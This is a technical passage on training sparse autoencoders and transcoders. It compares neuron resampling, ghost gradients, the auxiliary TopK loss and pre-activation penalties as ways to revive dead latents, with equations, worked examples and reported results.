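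Resetting Adam clears its running averages of the old weights' gradients, but after 12,500 silent steps these have almost vanished anyway. With Adam's common settings, the average of squared gradients has shrunk to about four millionths of its earlier value. A more serious problem is that the first update after a long silence is too large, and setting both averages to zero does not prevent this. Adam's correction for newly started averages would reduce that update to the size of the learning rate, but the correction depends on a step counter that common implementations keep for a whole weight matrix. A thorough reset would therefore need a separate counter for each restarted latent.

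Bricken and colleagues found that resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents that were likely to be interpretable. It also did better than giving dead latents new random weights. Since random weights can also make a latent fire again, this suggests that the direction of the new weights matters. However, they describe the evidence for their training changes as anecdotal and did not run rigorous ablations.

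### Loss spikes and accidental copies

Resampling causes sudden jumps in the loss, and Bricken and colleagues found that training diverges if latents are resampled too often. The restarted latents' zero bias may be part of the reason. With ReLU and no bias, a restarted latent fires on every input with a positive dot product with its encoder vector, not only on close matches to the sampled input. One latent adds little to the output, but tens of thousands restarted in the same step can add a lot.

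*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes a small project that trained SAEs with about 50,000 latents on a billion tokens, with three rounds of resampling. Training took around 20 hours. When many latents were dead, each round of resampling was a little like starting training again, because both parts of the loss jumped and the run had to continue long enough for them to settle.

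Resampling many latents at once may also create duplicates. If the code draws inputs with replacement, two dead latents can receive the same input. They then start with identical weights and remain copies because their gradients are also identical. With 65,536 dead latents and 819,200 inputs, uniform sampling would give about 2,600 such pairs, and favouring high-loss inputs would give more. Anthropic later wrote that its 2023 setup often produced many nearly identical latents in large dictionaries, though it did not trace them to resampling.

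### Latents that resampling does not catch

A resampled latent can die again, since it faces the same sparsity penalty as before. Bricken and colleagues resample dead latents only a few times, the last after 100,000 steps, so dead latents stay dead for the remaining 90% of the training run.

Resampling also misses latents that fire occasionally but do nothing useful. The density plots in *Towards Monosemanticity* often have two peaks, which in one example SAE lie at firing frequencies of about one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all latents around the higher-frequency peak were interpretable, but almost none around the lower-frequency one were. The window of 12,500 steps covers about 102 million activation vectors, so a latent that fires on one in 10 million will typically fire about ten times within it and won't count as dead under the paper's rule.

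Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found no dead latents. But more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and 95% of these rare latents fired together on one input. A dictionary can therefore have no dead latents even though most of its capacity is nearly worthless.

In its February 2024 notes, Anthropic proposed that training had never given such latents a useful decoder direction, so it pushes their activations down whenever they fire. On this account, a rarely firing latent is on its way to becoming dead. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that more of the rare latents died with longer training.

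This explanation is also the best argument for the two older remedies, neuron resampling and ghost gradients. Once a latent fires, something has to keep it active, and both methods try to ensure this by directing the latent toward something the dictionary reconstructs badly. They may not succeed often enough, however. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that more than half of the latents in a very large SAE could easily be dead even with resampling.

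### What resampling would have to change in a transcoder

In a transcoder, a restart has to draw on two vectors from the same token, the MLP input $x_s$ for the encoder and the output error $e_s = y_s-\hat y_s$ for the decoder. With $\mu$ as the average input and $\rho$ as a small fraction, a suitable restart would be

$$d_i = \frac{e_s}{\|e_s\|}, \qquad w_i = \rho\,\|e_s\|\,\frac{x_s-\mu}{\|x_s-\mu\|^2}, \qquad b_i = -\,w_i\cdot\mu .$$

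On the sampled token this gives a pre-activation of exactly $\rho\|e_s\|$. The latent writes that amount along the error, which multiplies the squared error by $(1-\rho)^2$, a 36% reduction at $\rho=0.2$. These formulas and the rest of the argument about transcoders here are inferred from the equations, not taken from a published recipe.

The decoder vector should point in the direction of the error rather than the output $y_s$, because the live latents already reconstruct part of $y_s$ and using all of $y_s$ would add that part again. The encoder vector's length also needs more care than in an SAE, because an MLP's inputs and outputs can differ in scale. A fixed fraction of the average encoder length could therefore make the correction far too large or too small.

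Subtracting $\mu$ matters most when the inputs have a large constant offset. Without the subtraction, all the sampled inputs would point in nearly the same direction. The restarted latents would then fire on almost every token, so resampling would turn dead latents into dense ones. An SAE is partly protected because it first subtracts its own bias from the input. In a CLT without encoder biases, the code could instead remove the component of $w_i$ along $\mu$, so that the offset no longer contributes to the pre-activation.

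Depending on the activation function, a weakly restarted latent may also stay dead. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, under which any positive pre-activation makes a latent fire. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 0.5, a latent restarted with a pre-activation of 0.2 still outputs zero. Under TopK, a latent fires only if its pre-activation is among the $K$ largest, and a deliberately weak one usually isn't. The restart therefore has to lower the threshold or give the latent a stronger initial response, and a stronger response causes a larger disturbance.

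For a CLT latent at layer $\ell$, the same token can supply all the decoder vectors, since it has an output error at every layer:

$$d_i^{\ell'} = \frac{e_s^{\ell'}}{E_s}, \qquad E_s = \sqrt{\sum_{k\ge\ell}\|e_s^{k}\|^2}, \qquad \ell'\ge\ell .$$

Dividing all the errors by one number keeps their relative sizes, so a layer with a larger error gets a longer decoder vector. The encoder formula is the same, except that $E_s$ replaces $\|e_s\|$. The probabilities for drawing tokens should likewise use only the errors at layer $\ell$ and later, since the latent cannot correct errors at earlier layers.

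It is less clear whether a latent should start by writing to all those layers. By layer 30, attention may have brought in information from other tokens that was unavailable at layer 2, and the error at layer 30 may depend on it. A latent at layer 2 would then start with a decoder vector for layer 30 that fits one token by accident. A more cautious restart would initialize only the decoder vector for the latent's own layer and set the others to zero. The zero vectors would still learn, because a decoder vector gets a gradient whenever its latent fires.

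The MLP's own weights are another source of directions. OpenMOSS's open training code for SAEs and transcoders has an option to initialise a transcoder's decoder vectors from the weights of the MLP layer it replaces. That option applies at the start of training, but a restart could similarly copy the output weights of a neuron that is active on the sampled token. This would give the latent a direction that the layer writes, though not necessarily one that the dictionary is missing.

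### A second pass for dead latents only

Ghost gradients leave a dead latent's weights in place and train them through a separate loss. Anthropic counted a latent as dead once it had gone 2 million tokens without firing. For each token, the training code first computes the ordinary error $e$. It then runs the dictionary again using only the set $D$ of dead latents, with an exponential in place of ReLU:

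$$g_i = \exp(a_i), \qquad u = \sum_{i\in D} g_i\,d_i .$$

Next it scales the combined output $u$ to half the length of the error and measures how far the result lies from the error:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ghost}} = \|e - s\,u\|_2^2, \qquad s = \frac{\|e\|}{2\,\|u\|} .$$

The code then multiplies this loss by a final factor $c$, which makes it numerically equal to the ordinary reconstruction loss, and adds the result to the total. It treats both $s$ and $c$ as constants when computing gradients.

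The exponential gets around the zero-gradient trap because it has a positive slope everywhere. Leaving out $c$, the gradient for a dead latent's pre-activation is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial a_i} = -2\,s\,e^{a_i}\;d_i\cdot(e-s\,u).$$

If the latent's decoder vector points towards the remaining error, training raises the latent's pre-activation, even if it is far below zero. The same loss also turns the decoder vector towards that error, so the latent's output should help reduce it once the latent fires.

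Scaling $u$ to half the length of the error leaves half the error even when $u$ points exactly along it. The code recomputes $s$ on every token, so larger pre-activations never remove this remainder. The gradient therefore keeps pushing a well-aligned latent upward until it fires and leaves the dead set.

Ghost gradients can in principle reach any dead latent, but they favour those that need the least change to start firing. Before Adam rescales the gradients, a latent with a pre-activation of −1 has about 3,000 times the weight of one at −9. The latents closest to firing also make up nearly all of $u$.

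Small mistakes in the code can disable the method without any obvious sign. The GPT-2 SAEs mentioned above at first used $\exp(\text{ReLU}(a_i))$. This equals 1 for every negative pre-activation, so its slope there is zero, and the decoder vectors could learn but the encoder vectors could not. At least 80% of latents were still alive in every layer, and all were alive in layers 6 to 11.

Training time fell from 20 hours to 3 because the new SAEs had half as many latents and used 300 million tokens instead of a billion. Together these changes reduce the work by a factor of 6.7, which accounts for the whole speedup, though the project had first credited it to ghost gradients. After finding the bug, the author explained that it had gone unnoticed because the new dictionary was smaller, and smaller dictionaries have fewer dead latents anyway. A corrected version did reduce the number of dead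 latents further.

*A note on ghost grads* describes another mistake in several implementations, which added the decoder bias to the ghost output. The ordinary reconstruction already contains that bias, so the reconstruction error does not. Dead latents trained this way would learn to cancel the bias. In a transcoder, whose decoder bias acts on every token, this could make revived latents more likely to become dense.

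### Alive, but no better than resampling

In Anthropic's first results, SAEs trained with ghost gradients ended with very few dead latents, often none, and performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live latents. Anthropic estimated that the method roughly doubles the compute needed. If compute grows in proportion to the number of latents, the method is worthwhile only when resampling would leave more than half of the latents dead.

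Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a replication from April 2024, was less favourable to ghost gradients. It tested SAEs on MLP neuron activations, MLP outputs and the residual stream, in models from a single layer up to Pythia-2.8B. It compared them on L0 and loss recovered, which measures how much of the language model's performance survives when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. Ghost gradients kept latents alive and did better than training with no remedy. But at a given L0, the resampled SAEs usually preserved more of the model's performance, so the number of live latents was evidently a poor guide to quality.

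Google DeepMind differentiated the ghost loss and found a likely reason. The combined ghost output has a fixed length relative to the error, so the update for each dead latent is inversely proportional to the number of dead latents. A single dead latent would get an update about 3,200 times as large as each of 3,200 dead latents would, and there is no obvious reason why it should need one that large.

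Multiplying the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead cancels this effect. With that change, ghost gradients performed about as well as resampling, particularly at an L0 between 20 and 100. Leaving out the factor $c$ made little difference. Google DeepMind kept resampling as its default.

The same flaw may explain why Anthropic's training loss got worse after it fixed a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training. Google DeepMind found that the bug also helped with the original loss, but not with the rescaled one. It conjectures that treating all latents as dead spreads the ghost gradient more thinly and so softens the excessive updates, which would no longer help once the rescaling has softened them.

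Ghost gradients also sometimes made training diverge. A latent that had been silent long enough to count as dead occasionally fired with a high activation, which made the exponential huge (about 22,000 at a pre-activation of 10). Google DeepMind fixed this by replacing the exponential with $\exp(\min(a_i,0))$, which is identical for negative pre-activations and never exceeds 1.

Training could also fail when the sparsity penalty was very small. Google DeepMind suspects that a good dense reconstruction needs only about a thousand latents, while the ghost loss pushes every latent to stay alive, including those that reconstruction does not need. Google DeepMind does not consider this serious, because such SAEs have far too high an L0 to be useful.

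Ghost gradients added less compute than Anthropic had estimated. Each training step took 50% longer because the decoder had to run twice, but total training time rose by about 25% or less because much of a run is spent loading data. Switching ghost gradients off partway through training did little harm.

Ghost gradients did comparatively better in SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and resampling in SAEs trained on MLP neuron activations. This seems to favour ghost gradients for transcoders, which also predict MLP outputs, but the evidence is indirect because those SAEs, unlike transcoders, took MLP outputs as their input. Google DeepMind was also unsure whether better tuning would remove the difference.

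### What replaced them

Anthropic soon became less confident in ghost gradients. In February 2024 it still described them as a big improvement for one-layer models but saw little difference on larger ones. In March it reported that, after bug fixes and other changes to training, several of its earlier improvements no longer helped. It also updated its January and February posts to note that its views on ghost gradients had changed.

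By April, Anthropic had a training setup in which fewer than 1% of latents were dead, meaning they had not fired in 10 million samples. The setup used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, and adding either one did not improve the loss. Among other changes, the sparsity penalty now started at zero and rose gradually. The setup worked for dictionaries of up to several million latents, so resampling and ghost gradients are probably not necessary for SAE training. The evidence is weaker for transcoders, which Anthropic did not test here. Anthropic also left open whether resampling low-value latents, rather than dead ones, might still help.

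Ghost gradients are, in principle, simple to adapt to a transcoder. The error $y-\hat y$ replaces the SAE's error, and the dead latents need no new starting directions. Anthropic's January notes describe early experiments with dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input, but they report the effect of ghost gradients only for autoencoders.

Ghost gradients are hard to use in a CLT because they require so much computation. The exponential is never zero, so on every token each dead latent contributes to the ghost output at every layer it can write to. In the JumpReLU CLT of Zhuo and colleagues, the ghost output would use about 486,000 latents and 37 billion decoder weights per token, if the dead latents are spread evenly over the layers. The roughly 360 latents that fire on a typical token use about 27 million decoder weights. A decoder routine that looks up only active latents,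 like the one in CLT-Forge, would save almost nothing during the second pass, which computes the ghost output. AuxK keeps the residual error as its target but avoids most of this computation by using only the strongest dead latents.

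## The auxiliary TopK loss

AuxK, the auxiliary TopK loss, trains a few hundred dead latents at a time to reconstruct the error left by the live latents. Gao and colleagues introduced it for SAEs in June 2024 and describe it as similar to ghost gradients. AuxK omits the exponential and the rescaling used in ghost gradients, and dead latents contribute at their ordinary activations. Other groups have since used it in per-layer transcoders and extended it to CLTs.

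### From the error to a gradient

The loss adds these operations to a training step:

1. Flag every latent that has not fired in the last 10 million tokens.
2. Run the dictionary as usual and compute its error $e$ on each token.
3. On each token, select the flagged latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them.
4. Multiply each selected latent's activation by its decoder vector and add up the results to get $\hat e$.
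5. Add the squared distance between $e$ and $\hat e$ to the loss, with a weight of 1/32.

With $A$ as the set of latents selected in step 3,

$$\hat e = \sum_{i\in A}\max(0,a_i)\,d_i, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{aux}} = \|e-\hat e\|_2^2, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{total}} = \mathcal L + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}} .$$

Write $r = e-\hat e$ for the part of the error that is still missing. A selected latent with a positive pre-activation then gets the gradients

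$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial a_i} = -2\,r\cdot d_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,a_i\,r .$$

Suppose the live latents leave an error of $e = (2, 1)$ on some token, and the dictionary has two dead latents.

| Dead latent | Pre-activation | Decoder vector | Contribution to $\hat e$ | Gradient for the pre-activation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
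| A | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | −2.8 |
| B | 0.5 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) | +3.0 |

Together they produce $\hat e = (0.6, -0.5)$, which leaves $r = (1.4, 1.5)$ and an auxiliary loss of 4.21. After weighting, this adds about 0.13 to the total loss. Gradient descent raises A's pre-activation and lowers B's. Both decoder vectors move towards $(1.4, 1.5)$, so B's, which points the wrong way, starts to turn around. However, B's pre-activation may drop below zero before its decoder vector has turned far enough, and B then gets no more gradient from this token.

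Gao and colleagues set the number of selected latents to a power of two near half the width of the activation vector. They found that neither this number nor the loss's weight of 1/32 matters much. Adam is probably one reason the weight matters little. A dead latent gets gradient only from AuxK, and Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so a constant factor in front of the loss mostly cancels. The weight should matter more for parameters that also get gradient from the main loss, such as an SAE's input bias.

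### Cost and evidence in autoencoders

AuxK increased computation by about 10%, because the encoder has already computed every pre-activation and the decoder has to process only a few hundred more latents. In very large runs, the auxiliary loss was occasionally NaN, so the training code sets it to zero in those cases to prevent one bad value from ruining the run. The code also normalises the auxiliary loss separately for each token, because the size of the error changes during training.

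Only 7% of latents were dead in the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, which had 16 million latents. They used AuxK and initialised each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector, and they attribute the low death rate mostly to the combination. In a test on GPT-2 with about 2 million latents, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell, whether they used one of these measures or both. A transcoder cannot simply copy that initialisation, so the 7% is a poor guide to how many latents would die in a transcoder trained with AuxK.

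AuxK also did not clearly beat resampling at keeping latents alive. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 with four rounds of resampling, and these ended with about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer. But AuxK changes weights gradually, which avoids the jumps in loss that follow a mass restart.

### In per-layer transcoders

AuxK works for a per-layer transcoder as easily as ghost gradients do, where $e$ is the error in the predicted MLP output. The decoder vector moves towards that error, and the encoder vector moves along the MLP's input.

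In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used AuxK to train a TopK transcoder for every MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so that they could detect faulty reasoning steps from the shape of attribution graphs. Each transcoder has 131,072 latents, with 128 active per token. Training made four passes over 10 billion tokens of web text on 32 H200 GPUs. They counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activating, and gave the auxiliary loss its usual weight of 1/32. They report no dead rate in their account of the training, so their work is evidence that AuxK is practical at this size, but not of how well it works.

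*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) uses TopK transcoders to replace the layers that pass text information into an image generator. It changes the auxiliary loss so that the dead latents learn to predict the layer's whole output instead of the remaining error. This seems a worse target, because the live latents already reconstruct most of the output and a dead latent trained on all of it may become a near-copy of a live one.

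The loss still helped Kumar and colleagues remove chosen concepts from generated images. On one image model, adding it to plain reconstruction training raised the average of three scores from 58.0 to 59.3. Adding it to a version also trained to reconstruct with four times as many active latents raised the average from 62.7 to 72.2. These scores measure how well the transcoder removes chosen concepts and preserves others, so a better score does not necessarily mean fewer dead latents.

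### Pooling dead latents across a CLT

A CLT has an error at every layer, and a dead latent could help with several of them. Zhuo and colleagues therefore rank the dead latents of all layers together, with the same score that decides which latents fire in their CLT:

$$s_i^{\ell} = \max(a_i^{\ell},0)\,\|d_i^{\ell}\|,$$

where $d_i^{\ell}$ is all of the latent's decoder vectors joined end to end. On each token, the auxiliary loss selects the $K$ dead latents with the highest scores, with $K = 360$ for the whole model once training has settled. With $A$ as the selected set, their auxiliary activations are

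$$\tilde z_i^{\ell} = a_i^{\ell} \ \text{ if } (i,\ell)\in A, \ \text{ otherwise } 0 .$$

The ordinary decoder then writes them to their own layer and every later one, and the loss adds up what remains of the error at each layer:

$$\hat e^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\tilde z^{\ell'}, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{aux}} = \sum_{\ell}\|e^{\ell}-\hat e^{\ell}\|_2^2 .$$

A dead latent at layer 20 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base thus gets a gradient from the errors at layers 20 to 36. The auxiliary loss again has a weight of 1/32.

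Ranking by decoder norm favours latents in early layers, because they have more decoder vectors. Under the initialisation that Zhuo and colleagues describe, the joined norm of a latent that writes to $m$ of $L$ layers starts at about $\sqrt{m/(3L)}$, which is 0.58 at layer 1 and 0.10 at layer 36. A dead latent in the last layer therefore needs a pre-activation six times as large as one in the first layer to get the same score. If many early latents are dead, they could take most of the 360 places and leave dead latents in late layers with little gradient. This is an inference from the formula, and a count of dead latents by layer would show whether it happens.

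The amount of compute AuxK adds depends heavily on the decoder routine. AuxK runs the decoder twice per step, and a CLT's decoder is far larger than its encoder. By Zhuo and colleagues' operation counts, AuxK nearly doubles the arithmetic of a training step if the decoder multiplies by every latent, including the inactive ones, but adds less than 1% if the decoder looks up only the selected latents. These figures leave out memory traffic and communication between GPUs.

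About 3% of the latents in these TopK CLTs were dead, which is the best direct evidence that AuxK works in a CLT. But all three versions used the loss, so the comparison cannot show how many latents would have died without it.

### Latents the loss cannot reach

AuxK can train a dead latent only if its pre-activation is positive on some token. The formula applies ReLU before decoding, so a latent with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing to $\hat e$ and gets no gradient. Simon and colleagues examined how this affects SAEs trained on activations with a large constant offset.

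AuxK can reach only the dead latents that have positive pre-activations but never make the top $K$. These latents revive even without AuxK as live latents reduce their activations, and in synthetic runs at $\gamma = 20$ ($\gamma$ measures how far the offset outweighs the signal), AuxK did not noticeably speed up their revival. AuxK also did not revive latents whose pre-activations were negative on every input, but its visible benefit was that fewer latents entered that state.

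The latents that AuxK saved had dropped out of the top $K$, and their pre-activations would otherwise have fallen below zero. AuxK gives these latents a gradient while their pre-activations are still positive, which helps keep them positive. It did not noticeably help the SAE's bias learn the offset faster, so latents whose pre-activations started out negative on every input recovered no faster.

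At a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, most of the negative latents were negative from the start, so AuxK has less to prevent. But in a synthetic run at $\gamma = 40$, AuxK brought the number of dead latents close to zero after about 800,000 steps, which fits this account poorly. Simon and colleagues write that AuxK gave a gradient to latents that would otherwise have been stuck, but by their own analysis it gives none to negative latents. The loss may affect those latents indirectly, in a way this account leaves out.

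Their clearest result on real activations comes from SAEs on layer 24 of the protein model ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8. Around 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without AuxK, and around 25% with it. Centring the activations kept the share near zero throughout training. Slow detection cannot explain the 25% that remained dead with AuxK, because latents were flagged as dead after only 256,000 inputs.

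A better explanation may be that AuxK can revive nearly all latents except those that start out negative on every input. At $\gamma = 8$, the formula for death by ReLU predicts that about 30% of latents start out this way, which is close to the share that AuxK failed to revive, though the match could be a coincidence.

A transcoder should be worse off here, because it has no shared bias that could slowly raise negative pre-activations. It would therefore make sense to record each dead latent's largest pre-activation over a sample of tokens before relying on AuxK. AuxK can train the latents whose pre-activations are sometimes positive. If most latents' pre-activations are always negative, centring the inputs or setting the encoder biases is more likely to help.

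### Letting negative latents through

In October 2026, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, proposed a small change to reach these latents. They train SAEs on models that process both images and text, and found that many inactive latents had negative pre-activations. In the auxiliary loss only, they replace ReLU with a leaky rectifier:

$$\phi(a) = a \ \text{ if } a\ge 0, \qquad \phi(a) = 0.01\,a \ \text{ if } a<0 .$$

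The slope of 0.01 gives negative latents a gradient while keeping them from dominating $\hat e$. When Yao and colleagues tried raw pre-activations instead, $\hat e$ was about 7 to 14 times as large as the error it was supposed to match. They also rejected softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because it outputs about 0.69 at a pre-activation of zero, and these outputs add up across a large dictionary.

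They checked the change on a synthetic case in which some dead latents stayed negative on every input. Those latents had zero gradient with ReLU but a nonzero gradient with the leaky rectifier. The check did not measure whether the latents became active again.

There is reason to doubt that they would come back in a useful form. Return to the token with the error $(2, 1)$, and suppose latent B now has a pre-activation of −0.5 and a decoder vector of $(0, 1)$, so that firing would help. Latent A is unchanged. B contributes $-0.005\,(0,1)$, which leaves $r = (1.4, 1.005)$. The gradients for B are

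$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial a_B} = -2(0.01)(1.005) \approx -0.02, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial d_B} = -2(-0.005)\,r \approx (0.014,\ 0.010).$$

The first gradient raises B's pre-activation, as intended. The second moves B's decoder vector away from the error, because a latent with a negative activation reduces the error most when its decoder vector points in the opposite direction. If the decoder vector turns far enough before B starts to fire, the first gradient changes sign and lowers B's pre-activation further. B would then end up reconstructing errors with negative activations, which never occur in the real dictionary.

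Ghost gradients avoid this problem because the exponential is always positive. A simple fix for the leaky version would be to block the decoder's gradient whenever the pre-activation is negative. Both the problem and the fix follow from the equations, but how often the problem occurs in practice is an open question, since the errors and pre-activations vary from token to token.

The leak also has no effect on a token where positive dead latents fill every place in the auxiliary selection. The cross-layer loss has the same limitation. As written, it keeps the raw pre-activation of each selected latent, so a negative latent could get a gradient if selected. But all negative latents score zero, so they are selected only when there are too few positive dead latents to fill the 360 places. With roughly 38,000 dead latents left at the end of training, that would happen only on tokens where fewer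 than 1% of them are positive. The low dead rate in those CLTs, which have no biases, therefore suggests that few of their latents were negative on every token to begin with.

### Alive but hardly ever active

AuxK, like resampling, can leave latents that fire too rarely to be useful. *SynthSAEBench* reports that in BatchTopK SAEs trained with AuxK on synthetic activations, the number of dead latents rose at the lowest L0 setting, an average of 15 active latents per input. Many of these latents did fire occasionally, but far too rarely for the window used to detect dead latents. The paper interprets this as training having settled into a poor local minimum, a solution that small changes to the weights cannot improve.

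Even the rarest feature in the synthetic benchmark is set to occur in about one input in 2,000, or about 500 times in the million inputs used to count dead latents. A latent that never or almost never fires on those inputs therefore cannot reliably detect any of the benchmark's features. In a real language model, nobody knows how rare the rarest concept is, so it would be harder to tell whether a latent that fires this seldom represents a very rare concept.

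Part of the reason may be that a dead latent can reduce the auxiliary loss with a smaller activation than it needs to fire in the dictionary. In the auxiliary loss, it competes only with other dead latents, and its pre-activation has to grow only until it fits the remaining error. To fire in the dictionary, it must also outrank live latents. If the smallest activation in the top $K$ on some token is 2, a latent that best corrects the error with an activation of 0.8 will not fire there. A lower L0 raises this threshold, which fits the pattern in *SynthSAEBench*, although the paper does not test this explanation.

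Training dead latents on an error closer to the one they need to reduce can help. *SynthSAEBench* also trains Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested groups of latents each have to reconstruct the activation on their own. The first 128 latents leave a much larger error than the full dictionary does, so standard AuxK, which uses the full dictionary's error, trains the dead latents among them on the wrong target. A separate auxiliary loss for each group reduced but did not eliminate dead latents. The cross-layer loss for CLTs similarly trains each latent only on errors at layers it can write to.

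As with resampling, the auxiliary loss misses latents that fire rarely but at least once per dead window. In the CLT runs of Zhuo and colleagues, the window is about 8.2 million tokens, so a latent that fires once every 8 million tokens never gets a gradient from the auxiliary loss. It gets an ordinary gradient on only about 400 of the 3.2 billion training tokens. A completely silent latent with positive pre-activations could get an auxiliary gradient on far more tokens. The reported dead rate uses the same window, so it would not reveal these rarely firing latents, but a histogram of firing frequencies would.

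## Penalties on the pre-activations of silent latents

The pre-activation penalty is a small extra loss that pushes up a latent's pre-activation on every token where the latent does not fire. It can therefore train a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token, which AuxK cannot do. The penalty comes from Anthropic's January 2025 notes on training SAEs and related dictionaries, including ones that predict one activation from another, as transcoders do. Anthropic calls it "extremely helpful" for reducing dead latents, but gives no figures and did not extensively ablate its training recipe.

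Anthropic's CLTs probably used the penalty too. In their CLT paper, Ameisen and colleagues list only a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty, and refer to an earlier training setup for further details. But Lindsey and colleagues, a group that includes Ameisen, attribute the pre-activation penalty to that paper.

### A formula at odds with its name

In the notation used so far, Anthropic's published formula is

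$$\mathcal L_P = \lambda_P\sum_i \max(0,\ \theta_i - z_i)\,\|d_i\|, \qquad \lambda_P = 3\times 10^{-6},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the latent's threshold, $z_i$ its activation and $d_i$ its decoder vector. Taken literally, this would not revive a latent with negative pre-activations. A silent latent has $z_i = 0$, so it adds the same amount to the loss whether its pre-activation is −0.01 or −50. Training could reduce that amount only by lowering the threshold or shortening the decoder vector. The recipe keeps thresholds above zero, so a latent with a pre-activation of −0.5 would stay silent however far its threshold fell.

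The name "pre-act loss" suggests that the pre-activation $a_i$ belongs where the formula has $z_i$:

$$\mathcal L_P = \lambda_P\sum_i \max(0,\ \theta_i - a_i)\,\|d_i\| .$$

Draye and colleagues write the penalty this way for CLT-Forge, and the rest of this section assumes their version. Two other open-source libraries, SAELens for SAEs and Cross-Layer Coding for CLTs, also offer the penalty. Their guides, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders* and Tigges's *Cross-Layer Coding* (2025), both use Anthropic's coefficient of $3\times10^{-6}$ in an example but do not spell out the formula, so users need to check the code to see which quantity the loss contains.

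### The gradient for one latent

Take a latent with a threshold of 0.1, a pre-activation of −0.5 and a decoder vector of length 1. It is 0.6 below its threshold and adds $1.8\times10^{-6}$ to the loss. Its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_P}{\partial a_i} = -3\times10^{-6}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L_P}{\partial \theta_i} = 3\times10^{-6}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L_P}{\partial d_i} = 1.8\times10^{-6}\,\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|} .$$

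Gradient descent therefore raises the pre-activation, lowers the threshold and shortens the decoder vector. The gradient for the pre-activation does not weaken with distance from the threshold, whereas ghost gradients have almost no effect on latents far below zero.

Plain gradient descent on the encoder bias alone, with Anthropic's default learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, would need about a billion steps to close the gap of 0.6. Adam rescales the gradient, so the bias of a completely silent latent rises by about $2\times10^{-4}$ per step and closes the gap in about 3,000 steps.

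### Why the coefficient is so small

The penalty's coefficient, like AuxK's weight, hardly matters for a latent that never fires. It matters once the latent fires on some tokens, because the penalty then competes with the sparsity penalty. In a CLT with 1.18 million latents, of which 360 fire on a typical token, the sparsity penalty pushes down those 360 while the pre-activation penalty pushes up nearly all the others. Anthropic advises scaling the coefficient down, relative to those of the other losses, by roughly the typical firing frequency. If that frequency is one in 100,000 and the sparsity coefficient is 10, this gives $10^{-4}$. Anthropic's own value is about 30 times smaller.

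A useless latent shows what the coefficient controls. Suppose its decoder vector on average neither reduces nor increases the error. When it fires just above its threshold, the sparsity penalty pushes its pre-activation down with a gradient of

$$\lambda\,c\,\|d_i\|\,\text{sech}^2(c\,\|d_i\|\,\theta_i) \approx 34,$$

using $\lambda = 10$, $c = 4$, $\theta_i = 0.1$ and $\|d_i\| = 1$. When the latent is silent, the pre-activation penalty pushes it up with a gradient of only $3\times10^{-6}$. If $p$ is the share of tokens on which it fires, the two pushes cancel when

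$$34\,p = 3\times10^{-6}\,(1-p),$$

so $p$ is about one in 11 million. If the latent fires less often than this, its bias rises, and if it fires more often, its bias falls. The table repeats the calculation for larger coefficients.

| Coefficient $\lambda_P$ | How often a useless latent fires |
|---:|---:|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | once in 11 million tokens |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | once in 1.1 million tokens |
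| $3\times10^{-3}$ | once in 11,000 tokens |
| 10 | on 23% of tokens |

If the pre-activation penalty's coefficient were as large as the sparsity penalty's, even a useless latent would be dense. These figures come from the equations, with the threshold and decoder vector held fixed, so a real training run could give different ones.

The coefficient is therefore meaningful only relative to the sparsity penalty. Tigges's JumpReLU example pairs a coefficient of $3\times10^{-6}$ with a sparsity coefficient of 0.001 and $c = 1$. If the library sums both losses over latents in the same way, a useless latent would fire about once in 330 tokens, and 10,000 of them would add about 30 active latents per token. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) uses a coefficient of $10^{-5}$ with a sparsity coefficient of 2. If the same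 formula applies and $c = 4$, a useless latent in these CLTs would fire about once in 800,000 tokens.

### No information about what to represent

AuxK compares a dead latent's decoder vector with the remaining error, but the pre-activation penalty uses only the decoder vector's length. Suppose a dead latent has a pre-activation of −0.5 on the earlier token with the error $(2, 1)$. Firing would reduce the error if the latent's decoder vector is $(0, 1)$ and increase it if the vector is $(0, -1)$, but the penalty raises the pre-activation equally in both cases. The latent starts to learn a useful decoder direction only once it fires and the reconstruction loss gives its decoder vector a gradient.

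The penalty also says very little about when the latent should fire. For a latent that is silent on a whole batch, the gradients for its encoder vector and bias are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_P}{\partial w_i} = -\lambda_P\,\|d_i\|\,\bar x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L_P}{\partial b_i} = -\lambda_P\,\|d_i\|,$$

where $\bar x$ is the batch's average input. Individual tokens affect the result only through that average. Every silent latent gets pushed in the same direction, so the penalty does nothing to make revived latents different from one another.

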